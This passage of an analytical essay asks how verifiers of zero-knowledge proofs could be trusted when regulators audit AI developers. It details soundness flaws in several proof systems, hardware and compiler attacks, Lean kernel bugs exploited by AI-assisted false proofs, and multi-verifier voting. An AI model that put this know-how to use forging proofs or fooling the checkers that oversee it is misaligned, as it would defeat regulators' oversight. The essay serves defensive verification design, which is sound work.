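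One of those sums wasn't included in the hash that generates the Fiat–Shamir challenges, and nothing else tied it to the committed data, so the prover could choose it last. If a false lookup made the other sums add up to 5, the prover could report −5 for this one, bringing the total to zero. An automated AI auditor built by Sun's company, Axiom, found the flaw and used it to forge a proof of a wrong multiplication. Both of stwo-cairo's verifiers, one written in Rust and one designed for recursion, accepted the forgery.

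Starknet's users were in no immediate danger, because only an authorised prover could submit proofs, and an attacker would have had to control or compromise it. This restriction wouldn't help a regulator checking an AI developer, because the developer would be the authorised prover.

OSV's *GHSA-63x8-x938-vx33* (2026) describes a flaw in SP1's recursion circuit, which checks an inner proof as part of an outer one. The circuit took in the shape of the inner proof's tables twice, once to check the commitment and once to evaluate the committed polynomials, but didn't check that the two shapes matched. A malicious prover could therefore build a valid outer proof around an inner proof that SP1's ordinary verifier would have rejected.

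Nobody has demonstrated a complete forgery with this flaw, because changing one table tends to restrict what the prover can do with others. But SP1's designers hadn't planned that restriction, and the advisory warns against relying on it. The ordinary verifier was safe because it derives both uses of the shape from the same data, so it makes sense for an auditor to keep some of the inner proofs and check them directly.

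The flaws in Orchard, Jolt, stwo-cairo and SP1 have the same basic cause. In each case, the prover supplied a number, and one missing equality was enough to leave it unconnected to the data it was supposed to describe.

### Assumptions that may not hold

Correct software can still accept a false proof if the mathematics is weaker than people thought. Cryptographers have known for years that Fiat–Shamir, which assumes a truly random hash, can be insecure in protocols designed to fail. In 2025, *How to Prove False Statements*, by Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov, showed that it can also be insecure in a standard protocol. The paper attacks a version of GKR, which applies sumcheck to a circuit one layer at a time.

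The attack uses a circuit that calculates the Fiat–Shamir hash itself. The circuit can therefore compute the random point the verifier will check and make its true output and a false one agree at that point. Khovratovich and colleagues also showed that someone can rewrite any circuit so that it computes the same function but allows a false proof, so an auditor who knows only what a circuit computes can't be sure that proofs about it are sound.

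This result matters for AI because the developer designs the architecture. An ordinary neural network doesn't need to compute a cryptographic hash in its layers, so an auditor who can see the architecture should notice one that does. If the architecture is secret, the proof system has to rule out such circuits some other way, for example by allowing only a fixed list of standard operations.

Trusted setups can also fail when every participant is honest. In 2018, Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company that developed Zcash, found a mistake in the setup of Zcash's first proof system. The procedure produced extra values that it shouldn't have, and anyone who had them could have counterfeited coins. The ceremony was supposed to protect against dishonest participants, but the error was in the instructions they followed. Orchard, which Blockhead notes was the first Zcash pool that didn't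 need a setup, had a flaw in its circuit instead.

Many newer systems avoid a trusted setup by using hash-based commitments such as FRI. The prover commits to a longer, redundant version of a table, and the verifier checks random positions to test whether it comes from a polynomial. The number of positions depends on how likely each one is to expose cheating. If the committed table is twice as long as it needs to be, each position checked multiplies a cheating prover's chance of success by about 0.71 under the best proven bound. A stronger bound, which was only a conjecture, gives 0.5.

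- With the conjecture, 100 positions reduce the chance of success to about 2^−100.
- With the proven bound, the same 100 positions reduce it only to about 2^−50, and the verifier needs 200 positions to reach 2^−100.

Some developers relied on the conjecture because it allows shorter proofs. In November 2025, Elizabeth Crites and Alistair Stewart disproved its strongest form and proposed weaker versions to replace it. They did not attack any working system, but their result means that a claim of "100-bit security" means little unless the developer says whether it rests on a proven bound or a conjecture, and which conjecture. For a treaty, it seems sensible to insist on the proven bound and accept longer proofs.

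Quantum computers threaten the other family of commitments, which use elliptic curves. Google's results suggest that the danger may come sooner than expected. According to Trail of Bits, Google concluded that first-generation quantum computers could break an elliptic-curve key in as little as nine minutes. A prover able to do this could open old commitments to false values and forge new proofs. A proof reliably dated to before such machines existed would still be convincing, so a regulator should have an independent party timestamp the proofs it receives.

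According to Zcash's documentation, its developers have already designed Ironwood's coins so that their owners could recover them in a future system if the current cryptography fails, although this doesn't make the present protocol resistant to quantum attacks. A team of Zcash developers called Zakura also wants users to leave Sapling, an older pool from 2018. Sapling depends on pairings, an elliptic-curve technique that KZG also uses. CoinGape reports that the team mentions rumours of AI laboratories making breakthroughs in factoring large numbers, but treats them as unconfirmed and calls a practical attack on pairings highly speculative.

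### Audits and bounties

Developers have responded to these flaws mostly with more audits, larger bounties and formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof about the software. The reports on RISC Zero and SP1 came through bounty programmes, and StarkWare, which develops stwo-cairo, also paid Axiom a bounty.

Audits are valuable but quickly go out of date. The version of stwo-cairo that zkSecurity audited in July 2025 did tie the sum to the committed data. About eleven months later, developers reorganised the code and removed a check that the audit had relied on. Sun originally wrote that the flaw was already there when the code was audited, but corrected this in August 2026. In Jolt, zkSecurity found bugs in 2024 that would have let a malicious prover forge proofs. The developers fixed them, but this didn't prevent the later flaw.

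Audit time is also limited. zkSecurity's review of Orchard after the flaw lasted one week and involved two consultants. They found no problem that affected the deployed protocol, but warned that an area without findings could still have problems.

AI has made audits cheaper for everyone. Hornby used a commercial model, and Axiom's auditor needed only a general instruction to investigate stwo-cairo. Attackers can use similar tools and have no reason to report what they find. A developer with a large AI budget is especially able to search a verifier for flaws, so a regulator should assume the developer has done so.

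### What formal verification covered in SP1

Formal verification could in principle eliminate missing constraints, because it covers every possible input, including those that only a cheat would choose. In October 2025, Succinct Labs and the security company Nethermind announced that they had verified the core of SP1 with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. They listed 62 processor instructions. For each, a theorem was supposed to show that any numbers satisfying SP1's constraints describe a correct execution of the instruction under the official RISC-V specification.

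*On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube* (Gunton, 2026), published by the Ethereum Foundation's zkEVM team, reviews the theorems and reports that 51 of the 62 instructions had complete and correct proofs.

| Instructions | Claimed | Complete and correct | Problems with the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | One theorem had contradictory assumptions |
| Jumps, branches and two related instructions | 10 | 7 | One theorem left out some valid inputs, and two instructions had no theorem |
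| Loading and storing data | 11 | 4 | Six had unfinished proofs, four of them for the wrong specification, and one had no theorem |

Because of a copying mistake, the contradictory theorem assumed that the same number was both 0 and 1. Any statement follows from a contradiction, so the theorem was logically valid and Lean accepted it, but the theorem showed nothing about the instruction. The constraints turned out to be correct. Four other theorems compared instructions that load two or four bytes with the specification for loading one byte.

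The theorems also covered only one step at a time and assumed that each step's inputs matched the state of the processor. Proving a whole execution correct would also require verifying the parts that connect the steps and track memory, which Succinct had listed as unverified assumptions. The flaw in SP1's recursion was also outside the verified circuits.

One gap hid a bug. An instruction called JALR jumps to an address in the program, and the specification says that the processor must first set the last binary digit of the address to zero. A jump to 1,001 should therefore go to 1,000. SP1 left out this step, so it rejected 1,001 as not divisible by 4 and failed to produce a proof. The Lean theorem didn't cover this case because it assumed that the original address was always divisible by 4.

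The official RISC-V test suite exposed the bug. It caused a false reject rather than a false accept, since an honest prover couldn't prove that it had run an unusual but valid program. Compilers almost never produce such jumps, and Succinct fixed the bug in version 6.1.0. But a regulator that treats a missing proof as a violation could punish a developer for a bug in the zkVM.

Alex Hicks found the contradictory theorem and the wrong specifications later, in an audit that used a language model to list each theorem's assumptions and conclusion. Gunton recommends proving a few theorems about the whole system instead of many about small parts, and using automatic checks that rebuild the proofs whenever the relevant code changes. Lean's proof checker must also be correct, although the errors in the SP1 project were all in the statements people chose to prove.

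Verifying a model of the software instead of the software itself leaves another gap. Nethermind's *Towards Formal Verification of the First RISC-V zkVM* describes verifying RISC Zero's circuits in an intermediate form, before other software converts them to their final form. Nethermind acknowledges that, strictly speaking, this doesn't provide complete guarantees.

By early May 2026, weeks before Hornby found the flaw in Orchard, oxarbitrage's *Formally Verifying the Zcash Orchard Cryptographic Stack* had described a Lean project that ran from the elliptic curves up to the circuit components, with every claimed theorem checked. The flaw was in one of Orchard's circuit components, so the theorems must have either left out the faulty connection or described something different from the real code.

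After the flaw, zkSecurity produced a Lean proof of the entire Orchard payment circuit, and it considers it very likely that this work would have exposed any remaining soundness gap. But people and language models had translated the circuit into Lean by hand, and nothing automatically checks that the translation matches the original. One mismatch hid a problem in a hash component, which was unsound for empty messages. The language model had written its version so that messages always contained at least one element. Orchard never hashes an empty message with that component, so its users weren't at risk. The firm is now working on an automatic link between the proof and the code.

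### Why AI circuits are harder to get right

Orchard's circuit has 2,048 rows. It stayed the same for four years, and many experts studied it because money depended on it. Wang's NanoZK uses 131,072 rows for one part of a GPT-2 block. The number of different operations and the connections between them matter more than the number of rows, because a neural network repeats the same few operations many times. Chen and colleagues needed 61 operations to cover one set of standard models, and a forgotten constraint in any one operation could make every proof that uses that operation worthless.

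The connections between layers are particularly risky because they are the kind of equality that was missing in Orchard and Jolt. If a verifier failed to check one, every test with an honest prover would still pass.

AI architectures change much faster than payment systems. A new attention mechanism or way of routing tokens to experts needs new constraints, which change the circuit and its verification key. The regulator then has to check that the new key belongs to a correct circuit, possibly several times a year. It should rebuild the key from public source code, because a key supplied by the developer could belong to a circuit that is missing a constraint.

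Verifying circuits would be more manageable if a compiler assembled them from a small library. Experts could verify the 61 components and the rules for joining them once, and a new model built from the same components wouldn't need new proofs of circuit correctness. However, zkSecurity notes that the Halo2 library behind Orchard includes a SHA-256 circuit with known, serious soundness problems. Orchard doesn't use that circuit, but an AI project might use it to hash model weights.

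Automatically generated circuits may also hit rare cases that hand-written circuits never do. In July 2025, zkSecurity reported a flaw in Halo2 that broke soundness only in certain unusual circuits. No circuit known to be in use was affected at the time, but a compiler that produces thousands of different circuits has more chances to generate a vulnerable one.

Researchers have already described weaknesses of this general type in AI proof systems. Solberg reports a missing stopping rule in FlashProve, which is a gap in the statement rather than a forged proof. Solberg's own system would have been unsound if its lookups hadn't been split into groups, yet it would still have passed every test with an honest prover.

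## The machine that checks the proof

A verifier with no bugs in its code can still give the wrong answer, because it runs on a physical machine. It stores its result as one bit of memory, meaning "accept" or "reject", and a fault or an attacker can change that bit. The prover also chooses much of the data that the machine reads, and may use a capable AI to choose it.

### Random faults

Hardware fails far more often than the mathematics does. The earlier estimate for training clusters was one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours. Suppose that the verifier's hardware is equally reliable and that a check takes half a second, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ hours. The chance of an error during the check is then between

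1.4 × 10⁻⁴ / 10⁵ ≈ 10⁻⁹ and 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ / 10⁴ ≈ 10⁻⁸

A soundness error of 2^−100 is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, which is more than a billion trillion times smaller.

Very few of these hardware errors would cause a false accept, though. Many would hit memory that the check doesn't use again. An error that does reach the calculation changes a number in one of the equations. If the statement is true, that equation then fails, causing a false reject that the regulator can correct by running the check again. A false statement already makes some equation fail, and a random change is extremely unlikely to make that equation hold.

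The dangerous errors are the ones that affect the verifier's decision, such as an error in the bit that stores the result or in the instruction that tests it. *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine* (Govindavajhala and Appel, 2003) cites a study of ssh, a program for logging in to remote computers, in which an error in the program's stored instructions had about a 0.1% chance of compromising its security. If the same fraction of the verifier's errors turned "reject" into "accept", a dishonest prover would have to keep a machine busy with false proofs for about 1,100 to 11,000 years to expect one to pass, and the regulator would presumably notice the rejections before then.

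### Faults that an attacker prepares for

An attacker who controls what is in memory can make a random fault much more dangerous. Govindavajhala and Appel attacked the Java virtual machine, which checks untrusted programs before running them to make sure they can't access anyone else's data. Researchers had proved that the rules behind this check were sound, but the proofs assumed that the computer carries out its instructions correctly.

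The attacking program obeyed all the rules and passed the check. It then filled the memory with copies of one address and waited for a memory error. The copies were arranged so that a change to almost any bit of one would let the program write to any address. A single flipped bit in the program's data gave it control of the virtual machine about 70% of the time. When Govindavajhala and Appel flipped random bits anywhere in the computer's memory, the attack succeeded in 998 of 3,032 trials. The attack also worked when they caused real errors by heating the memory chips to 80–100 °C with a 50-watt lamp.

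A zero-knowledge verifier is harder to attack than the Java machine, which ran the attacker's program for as long as the attack needed. The verifier runs its own program and only reads the proof as data. It also finishes in half a second, which leaves little time for a fault to occur naturally.

An attacker can deliberately flip bits in a computer's memory by reading certain rows of a memory chip over and over, which disturbs the rows next to them. This effect is called Rowhammer. According to slides from Project Zero, Google's security research team, many memory modules from 2010 onwards had this flaw, and all three of the big manufacturers had shipped them. Yuan Xiao and colleagues at Ohio State University studied attacks between virtual machines that share a computer, and their USENIX conference abstract explains that an attacker with few privileges can change memory that they have no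 permission to access. A proof gives the prover little control over how the verifier's computer reads memory, but another customer's program on the same cloud server has much more. A regulator should therefore check proofs on a computer that runs nothing else.

Error-correcting memory also helps. It stores 72 bits for every 64 bits of data, enough to detect any one-bit or two-bit error. Govindavajhala and Appel recommend it, but they warn that its designers had natural faults in mind, and an attacker might flip three bits at once. They also advise shutting the machine down if errors suddenly become frequent.

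A design flaw in the processor can be worse than a fault, because an attacker can trigger it every time. In 1994, people discovered that Intel's Pentium processor gave slightly wrong answers to some divisions. Intel estimated that the error affected about one in nine billion random divisions. But anyone who knew about the flaw could choose numbers that always triggered it, such as 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727. A prover who found a similar flaw in the verifier's processor could search for a false proof containing numbers that trigger it.

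### Hostile proofs in Lean

The best-documented case of proofs built to fool a checker comes from formal mathematics. Lean, the program that checked the theorems about SP1, is both a programming language and a proof assistant, which is software for writing proofs that a computer can check. A person or an AI can find a proof by any method. Lean translates it into a simple logical language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. According to Lean (2026), the official kernel is a C++ program, and other people have written independent ones. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare the kernel to a cryptographic verifier because both are small trusted programs that check the results of an untrusted search.

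Lean's proofs are not zero-knowledge proofs. The kernel reads the whole argument and doesn't rely on random checks, so in principle it has no soundness error. But a single false accept would be disastrous. Lean has a statement called False, which should have no proof, and an attacker who gets the kernel to accept a proof of it can prove anything.

On 21 August 2026, Lean's developers fixed one bug that allowed this. Lean counts the references to each object in memory and reuses the object's space when the count reaches zero. The counter has 32 bits, so an attacker who created enough references could make it wrap around, and Lean could then reuse memory that the kernel still needed. According to Lean's release notes, an attacker could extend this into a proof of False on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory. That figure is presumably because a signed 32-bit counter overflows after about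 2.1 billion references, which take up 17 GB at eight bytes each. The counter now freezes instead of wrapping around, so the object stays in memory permanently, which wastes space but is safe.

The same release dealt with a problem in GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers. GMP versions before 6.3.0 had bugs that could make Lean produce wrong results in rare cases. Lean's portable Linux releases had been using GMP 6.1.2, which came with an old set of components the developers had chosen so that Lean would run on more systems.

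The release also limits the size of the numbers the kernel computes to 128 MB by default. Without a limit, a short proof can require an enormous amount of memory. For example, 2 to the power of 10¹¹ can be written in a few characters, but it takes up 12.5 GB in binary.

Lean's notes for September credit the discovery of the counter overflow to Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who used the company's internal models. The notes explain that an attacker has to construct the input deliberately, so the flaw matters only to people who check proofs from untrusted sources. A regulator is in exactly that position. Lean's guidance on checking proofs classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious. (The kernel's own logic also contained errors, several of which Lean's developers fixed in August, but those would mislead a perfect machine too.)

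Lean had fixed another memory flaw in April, this one in its runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every Lean program. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how the flaw was found. Ten AI agents had written a compression program called lean-zip and proved in Lean that its decompression exactly reverses its compression. A researcher removed the proofs, so that they wouldn't discourage an attacker, and had Anthropic's Claude test the code. After more than 105 million test runs, Claude had found no memory flaws in the verified program, but it had found the one in the runtime. A 156-byte file could make the runtime reserve about 23 bytes and then try to read far more data into them. Lean's fix makes the program stop with an error instead.

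The theorems about lean-zip were still correct, but they assumed that the runtime worked. Every proof about software makes some assumption of this kind. For high-risk proofs, Lean's guidance recommends a tool called comparator, which builds the proof in an isolated environment and can check it with more than one kernel. The guidance also lists what users must still trust, including the isolation and the absence of a bug shared by all the kernels. The list doesn't mention hardware, but comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, says that the isolation software depends on the operating system and the hardware.

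Lean's kernel has a harder job than a zero-knowledge verifier because it carries out whatever computation the proof calls for, while the verifier performs a largely fixed sequence of operations. The counter overflow therefore has no obvious equivalent in a well-designed verifier. The GMP bugs are more relevant, because verifiers that use elliptic curves do all their work on very large numbers.

There doesn't seem to be a public case of anyone forging a zero-knowledge proof by exploiting the verifier's hardware. The forgeries against Google's program, Jolt and stwo-cairo all used mistakes in software. This is only mildly reassuring, because a successful attack would look like an ordinary acceptance and the attacker would have no reason to publish it.

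### Backdoors below the source code

Reading the verifier's source code doesn't rule out a backdoor, because the compiler that turns that code into machine code could add one. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described such a compiler in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. It added a backdoor whenever it compiled Unix's login program, and it built the same behaviour into every new version of itself that it compiled. The backdoor would survive even if the source code of both the login program and the compiler were clean.

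A compiler like this could make a verifier accept any proof that contained a certain 128-bit number. Testing wouldn't reveal it, since a random test would have about a 2^−128 chance of including that number. In 2005, David Wheeler proposed a defence in which an auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, uses the result to compile the same source code again, and compares the second result with the suspect compiler. If the suspect compiler contains nothing that isn't in its source code, and compilation is deterministic, the two are identical.

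No such comparison exists for chips. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) mentions an attack in which someone adds a tiny capacitor to a chip's design. A rare instruction charges the capacitor a little each time it runs, and once the charge is high enough, a backdoor opens. Inspectors would have to find that one component among millions or billions of others.

The risk is greatest when one state relies on another's chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that an international agreement can't depend on a single company's supply chain. They are referring to AI chips with built-in verification features, which only a handful of companies could supply. Checking a proof takes so little computation that a state has many more chips to choose from for that task.

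### Predictable randomness and false displays

In an interactive check, the prover can cheat if the verifier's random numbers are predictable. For almost two years, until May 2008, computers running Debian, a widely used version of Linux, generated predictable encryption keys from only about 32,768 possible starting values, because a programmer had removed the code that supplied most of the randomness.

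Suppose a verifier with the same flaw uses Freivalds' check on a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. The prover can list all 32,768 possible challenges in advance. In the earlier example, the prover added 5 to one entry and subtracted 3 from another so that the errors canceled for one challenge. With 4,096 entries in a row, the prover can choose errors that cancel for any 4,095 challenges at once. A false product would then pass with probability 4,095/32,768, about one in eight, no matter how large the field is.

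The Fiat–Shamir transformation removes this danger because the verifier only recomputes hashes. But an auditor who samples training steps still needs a secret random seed. The auditor could generate one by rolling dice, since 100 rolls have about 2^258 possible outcomes.

Malware could let a verifier reject a proof correctly and then display or record "accept". Something similar happened in February 2025, when thieves stole about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. They had tampered with the web software that its staff used to approve transfers, so the staff saw a routine transfer on the screen and signed a different one.

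A regulator can guard against a machine that wrongly reports a proof as valid by keeping the proof, the statement and the verification key, so that anyone can repeat the check on another machine. It can also mix known false proofs in with the real ones. If the screen shows that a false proof passed, something is wrong with the check. This test would still miss a backdoor that is triggered only by a secret number.

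### Is cheap hardware reliable enough?

Tegmark and Omohundro want AI systems to prove that their actions are safe before any hardware carries them out. They argue that even a superintelligent AI can't prove a falsehood, and that proofs are "cheap to check with inexpensive, extremely reliable hardware". Their example is Metamath, a system for formal mathematics with a proof checker written in 300 lines of Python.

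They are right that checking takes little computation. They are also right that it is reliable against random faults, since error-correcting memory and a repeated check on another machine make a false accept very unlikely. But their concern is a hostile superintelligence, and there is much weaker evidence that checking is reliable against a capable attacker. The 300 lines need a Python interpreter with hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and usually an operating system with tens of millions. The counter overflow in Lean showed that an AI may be able to make a machine accept a false statement even if it can't prove it.

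Their plan also relies on proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe to run. Govindavajhala and Appel warned 20 years earlier that their own attack could work against such systems, because the attacker supplies the program that runs after the check.

Tegmark and Omohundro sensibly would never let an AI write the proof checker, but a hostile proof can also exploit mistakes in a checker that people wrote. They list proofs of tamper detection, trustworthy sensors and chips that are easier to inspect as unsolved problems. Extremely reliable checking hardware is therefore better seen as a goal of their programme than as something they can already assume.

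### Who should own the machine

Small proofs bring that goal closer. zkComposer's proof for GPT-2 is 269 KB. A verifier that expects a proof of that size can reserve all its memory in advance and refuse anything longer. It doesn't need a network connection or 18 GB of memory, and it could run without a general-purpose operating system. The regulator could bring in the proof on a write-once disc and read the result from a single light. Even on a processor 1,000 times slower, a half-second check would take about eight minutes, so the regulator could use a very simple chip. Sable's 134.8 MiB proofs are less suitable for this machine.

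Keeping the machine offline makes it harder to attack but also harder to update. A regulator who installed a verifier and never updated it could be relying on an outdated arithmetic library, as Lean did. Updates should arrive on a disc, after someone has rebuilt them from public source code.

Because the proof is zero-knowledge, no secret enters the machine, and a thief who broke into it would learn nothing about the model. So each party can own a verifier, choose its chips and keep it in its own building, without letting anyone else inspect it. The prover shouldn't own or host the machine that the regulator relies on. This could easily happen when AI developers also sell cloud computing. If a regulator checked Google's proofs on a server rented from Google, Google would control the result.

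Nuclear inspectors have a much harder problem with their equipment. They can measure an object's radiation to confirm that it is a real warhead, but the measurements reveal secrets about its design. The usual solution is an information barrier, which analyses the measurements inside a sealed device and shows only a green or a red light. The host country worries that the device will leak the measurements, while the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it to show green. The two sides can build several copies and let the inspectors choose at random which ones to use and which to take apart. But the host is unlikely to let them take apart a device that has already measured a warhead, because it may contain secrets.

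To make the device easier to trust, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built one in 2019 around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in early Apple computers. Its designers are very unlikely to have planted a backdoor for warhead inspections, because nobody had planned those inspections yet, and the chip is simple enough to examine in detail.

Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston had proposed in 2014 to keep the secret out of the measurements. The host secretly loads each detector with a starting count before the inspection. If a genuine warhead would add 700 counts to a detector, for example, the host loads it with 300. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to 1,000, so the inspectors learn nothing about its design. One of the inspected objects is already known to be genuine, and the inspectors decide at random which set of detectors to use on each object, so the host can't prepare a special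 set for a fake.

A zero-knowledge proof gives an AI regulator the same advantage, but only for checking the proof. The network tap that links the proof to real machines still reads secret traffic inside the developer's building, so neither side can simply supply its own tap.

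## Using several independent verifiers

A regulator that can afford one verifier can easily afford several. The developer makes one proof and sends it to n verifiers. Each verifier is written by a different team in a different programming language, runs on a different kind of processor and belongs to a different party. Under a treaty, for example, two states could each supply one verifier and a neutral institute could supply a third. The parties treat the statement as proved only if all n verifiers accept the proof or, under a looser rule, if at least k do.

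If each check takes half a second, three verifiers need a second and a half of computing. Most of the effort goes into writing them. If a single computer counts the verdicts, a fault in it could turn three rejections into an acceptance. To avoid this, each verifier's owner can sign its verdict together with a hash of the proof and publish both, so that anyone can count the verdicts.

### The arithmetic of voting

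Let p be the chance that one verifier accepts a false proof. If the verifiers fail independently, the chance that all n accept the same false proof is p^n. With p = 10⁻³ and three verifiers, this is 10⁻⁹.

Verifiers that share a library, a specification or a misunderstanding don't fail independently. Safety engineers call a fault that defeats several components at once a common-mode failure. A simple way to allow for it is to assume that a share β of each verifier's failures hits all the others too. The chance of a false accept is then about

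βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

If β is 5%, the first term is 5 × 10⁻⁵ and the second is about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰. Shared failures therefore make the total about 50,000 times larger than p^n. Adding a fourth verifier, or a tenth, would reduce the total by less than 0.002%, while halving β would nearly halve it. Three verifiers with little in common are therefore better than ten that use the same arithmetic library.

Extra verifiers also create more opportunities for false rejects. If each one wrongly refuses a true proof with probability q, the chance that at least one of them does so is

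1 − (1 − q)^n

With q = 1%, this is about 3% for three verifiers and nearly 10% for ten. The table compares the possible rules for three verifiers with p = 10⁻³ and q = 1%.

| Votes needed to accept | False accepts, independent failures | False accepts, 5% shared | False rejects, independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of three | 10⁻⁹ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0% |
| Two of three | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.03% |
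| One of three | 3.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.9 × 10⁻³ | 0.0001% |

Once the verifiers share 5% of their failures, requiring all three to accept, rather than two, prevents very few false accepts and causes a hundred times as many false rejects. If random faults were the only danger, requiring two of three would be the better rule.

### When the verifiers disagree

The parties must agree beforehand on what a split vote means. Repeating the check on another machine will usually reveal a hardware fault. If the disagreement remains, the cause is in the code, and engineers can trace both programs to the first step where their results differ, as in refereed delegation. They can then compare that step with the proof system's written specification.

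A dispute rule must specify who makes this comparison, how long they have, and whether the developer may continue training or selling the model in the meantime. It must also address dishonest rejections, since requiring unanimous acceptance gives every owner a veto. An owner could deposit its verifier's source code with the other parties in advance, so that they could ignore any rejection they can't reproduce.

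If one verifier disagrees with the rest, it may be the only correct one, in which case the others contain a flaw that someone has just exploited. The parties would then have to recheck every earlier proof that relied on the flawed verifiers, preferably before publishing details of the flaw.

### A prover who looks for flaws

The formula p^n describes only accidental faults. A dishonest prover can obtain copies of the verifiers and test false proofs on them in private, much as it can retry a Fiat–Shamir challenge. Even if each random attempt had only a 10⁻⁹ chance of passing all three, a prover with 1,000 machines, each making two attempts per second, would expect to succeed in less than six days. A one-in-a-billion chance is excellent for accidental faults, but it is far higher than the 2^−127 chance of accepting a false proof that the cryptography itself allows.

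A competent attacker would read the code, find a flaw and build a proof that exploits it, rather than guess at random. That proof would pass every time. Security against such an attacker therefore depends on s, the chance of finding a usable flaw in a given verifier before its developers fix it.

Suppose s is 20% for each verifier, independently. The attacker then has a 0.8% chance of finding flaws in all three, but a 10.4% chance of finding them in at least two. This makes the attacker 13 times less likely to defeat the unanimous rule than the majority rule. That is the main reason to accept the unanimous rule's false rejects, which seemed hardly worthwhile against random faults alone.

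The 0.8% figure also applies only if the attacker can exploit all three flaws with a single proof. This may be impossible if fooling one verifier takes a malformed number that another verifier checks for. The three flaws can be unrelated, however, as long as one proof can combine them.

### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

The classic test of independence is John Knight and Nancy Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine worked separately from one specification to write 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program, which decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson admitted a version to the experiment only after it passed 200 random tests.

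They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. Of these programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with the roughly 130 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were natural. For example, several students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This gives the same answer in exact arithmetic, but the cosines of very small angles are so close to 1 that a computer may round them to the same number.

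Knight and Leveson's data imply that using multiple versions can prevent most failures, although their result is often taken to mean that multiple versions are useless. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, but their counts imply that three programs chosen at random failed together on only about one in a million. Requiring three programs to agree would therefore have removed more than 99.8% of the failures. It would still have been wrong to claim the rate predicted by independence, which is below one in a billion.

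Supporters of multiversion programming, notably Algirdas Avižienis, objected that a more disciplined development process would have removed many of the shared faults. They may be right, and the experiment covered only one problem. But professional developers also find some parts of a specification harder than others, so their programs could still share faults.

### Why separate teams make mistakes in the same places

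Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained this mathematically in 1985. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen team's program fails on the input x. The average of θ(x) over all inputs is the ordinary failure rate p. Two teams that never communicate both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so over all inputs the chance that both fail is

average of θ² = p² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams worked independently.

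For example, suppose that no program fails on 99% of inputs, and each program has a 10% chance of failing on each of the other 1%. Each program's average failure rate is still 10⁻³, but the probability that three programs all fail on the same input is 0.01 × 0.1³ = 10⁻⁵, which is 10,000 times the 10⁻⁹ from the simple formula. An attacker can try only the hard inputs, each of which has a 10⁻³ chance of fooling all three programs, so about a thousand attempts should be enough.

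Zero-knowledge verifiers also have inputs that are hard to handle correctly. In arithmetic modulo 97, for example, 97 is another way of writing 0, and a programmer may forget to reject it. Points on an elliptic curve that act like zero also often cause errors.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that programs written using deliberately different methods may fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent, provided the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for the other. This is an argument for giving the teams different designs to implement, rather than only having them work separately and in different programming languages.

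### How Lean's kernels failed

More recent evidence comes from people deliberately looking for flaws in Lean's proof checkers. Besides the official kernel in C++, Lean lists nanoda and nanobruijn, both written in Rust, and lean4lean, written in Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives the usual reason for having several checkers, which is that a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another.

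Writing another kernel can help even before anyone compares verdicts. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that verifying parts of one such kernel exposed a soundness bug, which the developers fixed.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture says that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Nobody knows whether this is true. Kumar's proof didn't settle the question, but the official kernel and a week-old copy of nanoda both accepted it.

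*Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (skybrian) quotes at length from the developers' account of how both verifiers accepted the same invalid proof. Lean's data types can have parameters, such as "numbers" in "list of numbers". In some nested types, the official kernel dropped any parameter that the type's contents didn't mention, so it never checked the expression supplied for that parameter. Kumar's proof supplied an invalid expression for such a parameter.

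nanoda did check that position. However, it had an unrelated flaw in how it handled expressions that extract one field from a data structure, because it didn't verify the name of the structure's type. The invalid expression was one that the old nanoda would accept. Each checker therefore failed for its own reason, on the same proof.

Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda flaw, and nanoda's developer had fixed it a week before the official kernel's flaw became known. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report. Anyone running the latest version of nanoda would have caught the false proof. A public fix also shows attackers the flaw in every copy that hasn't been updated, so a regulator with three verifiers has to patch all three quickly.

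Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of False and reported it, and Lean's developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. The flaw also worked against comparator, the recommended tool for checking hostile proofs, according to *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) from the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops the language.

lean4lean had the official kernel's flaw as well, because its code for these data types was a port of the official code. A vote between the official kernel, lean4lean and an up-to-date nanoda would therefore have gone two to one in favour of a proof of False. The unanimous rule would have rejected it.

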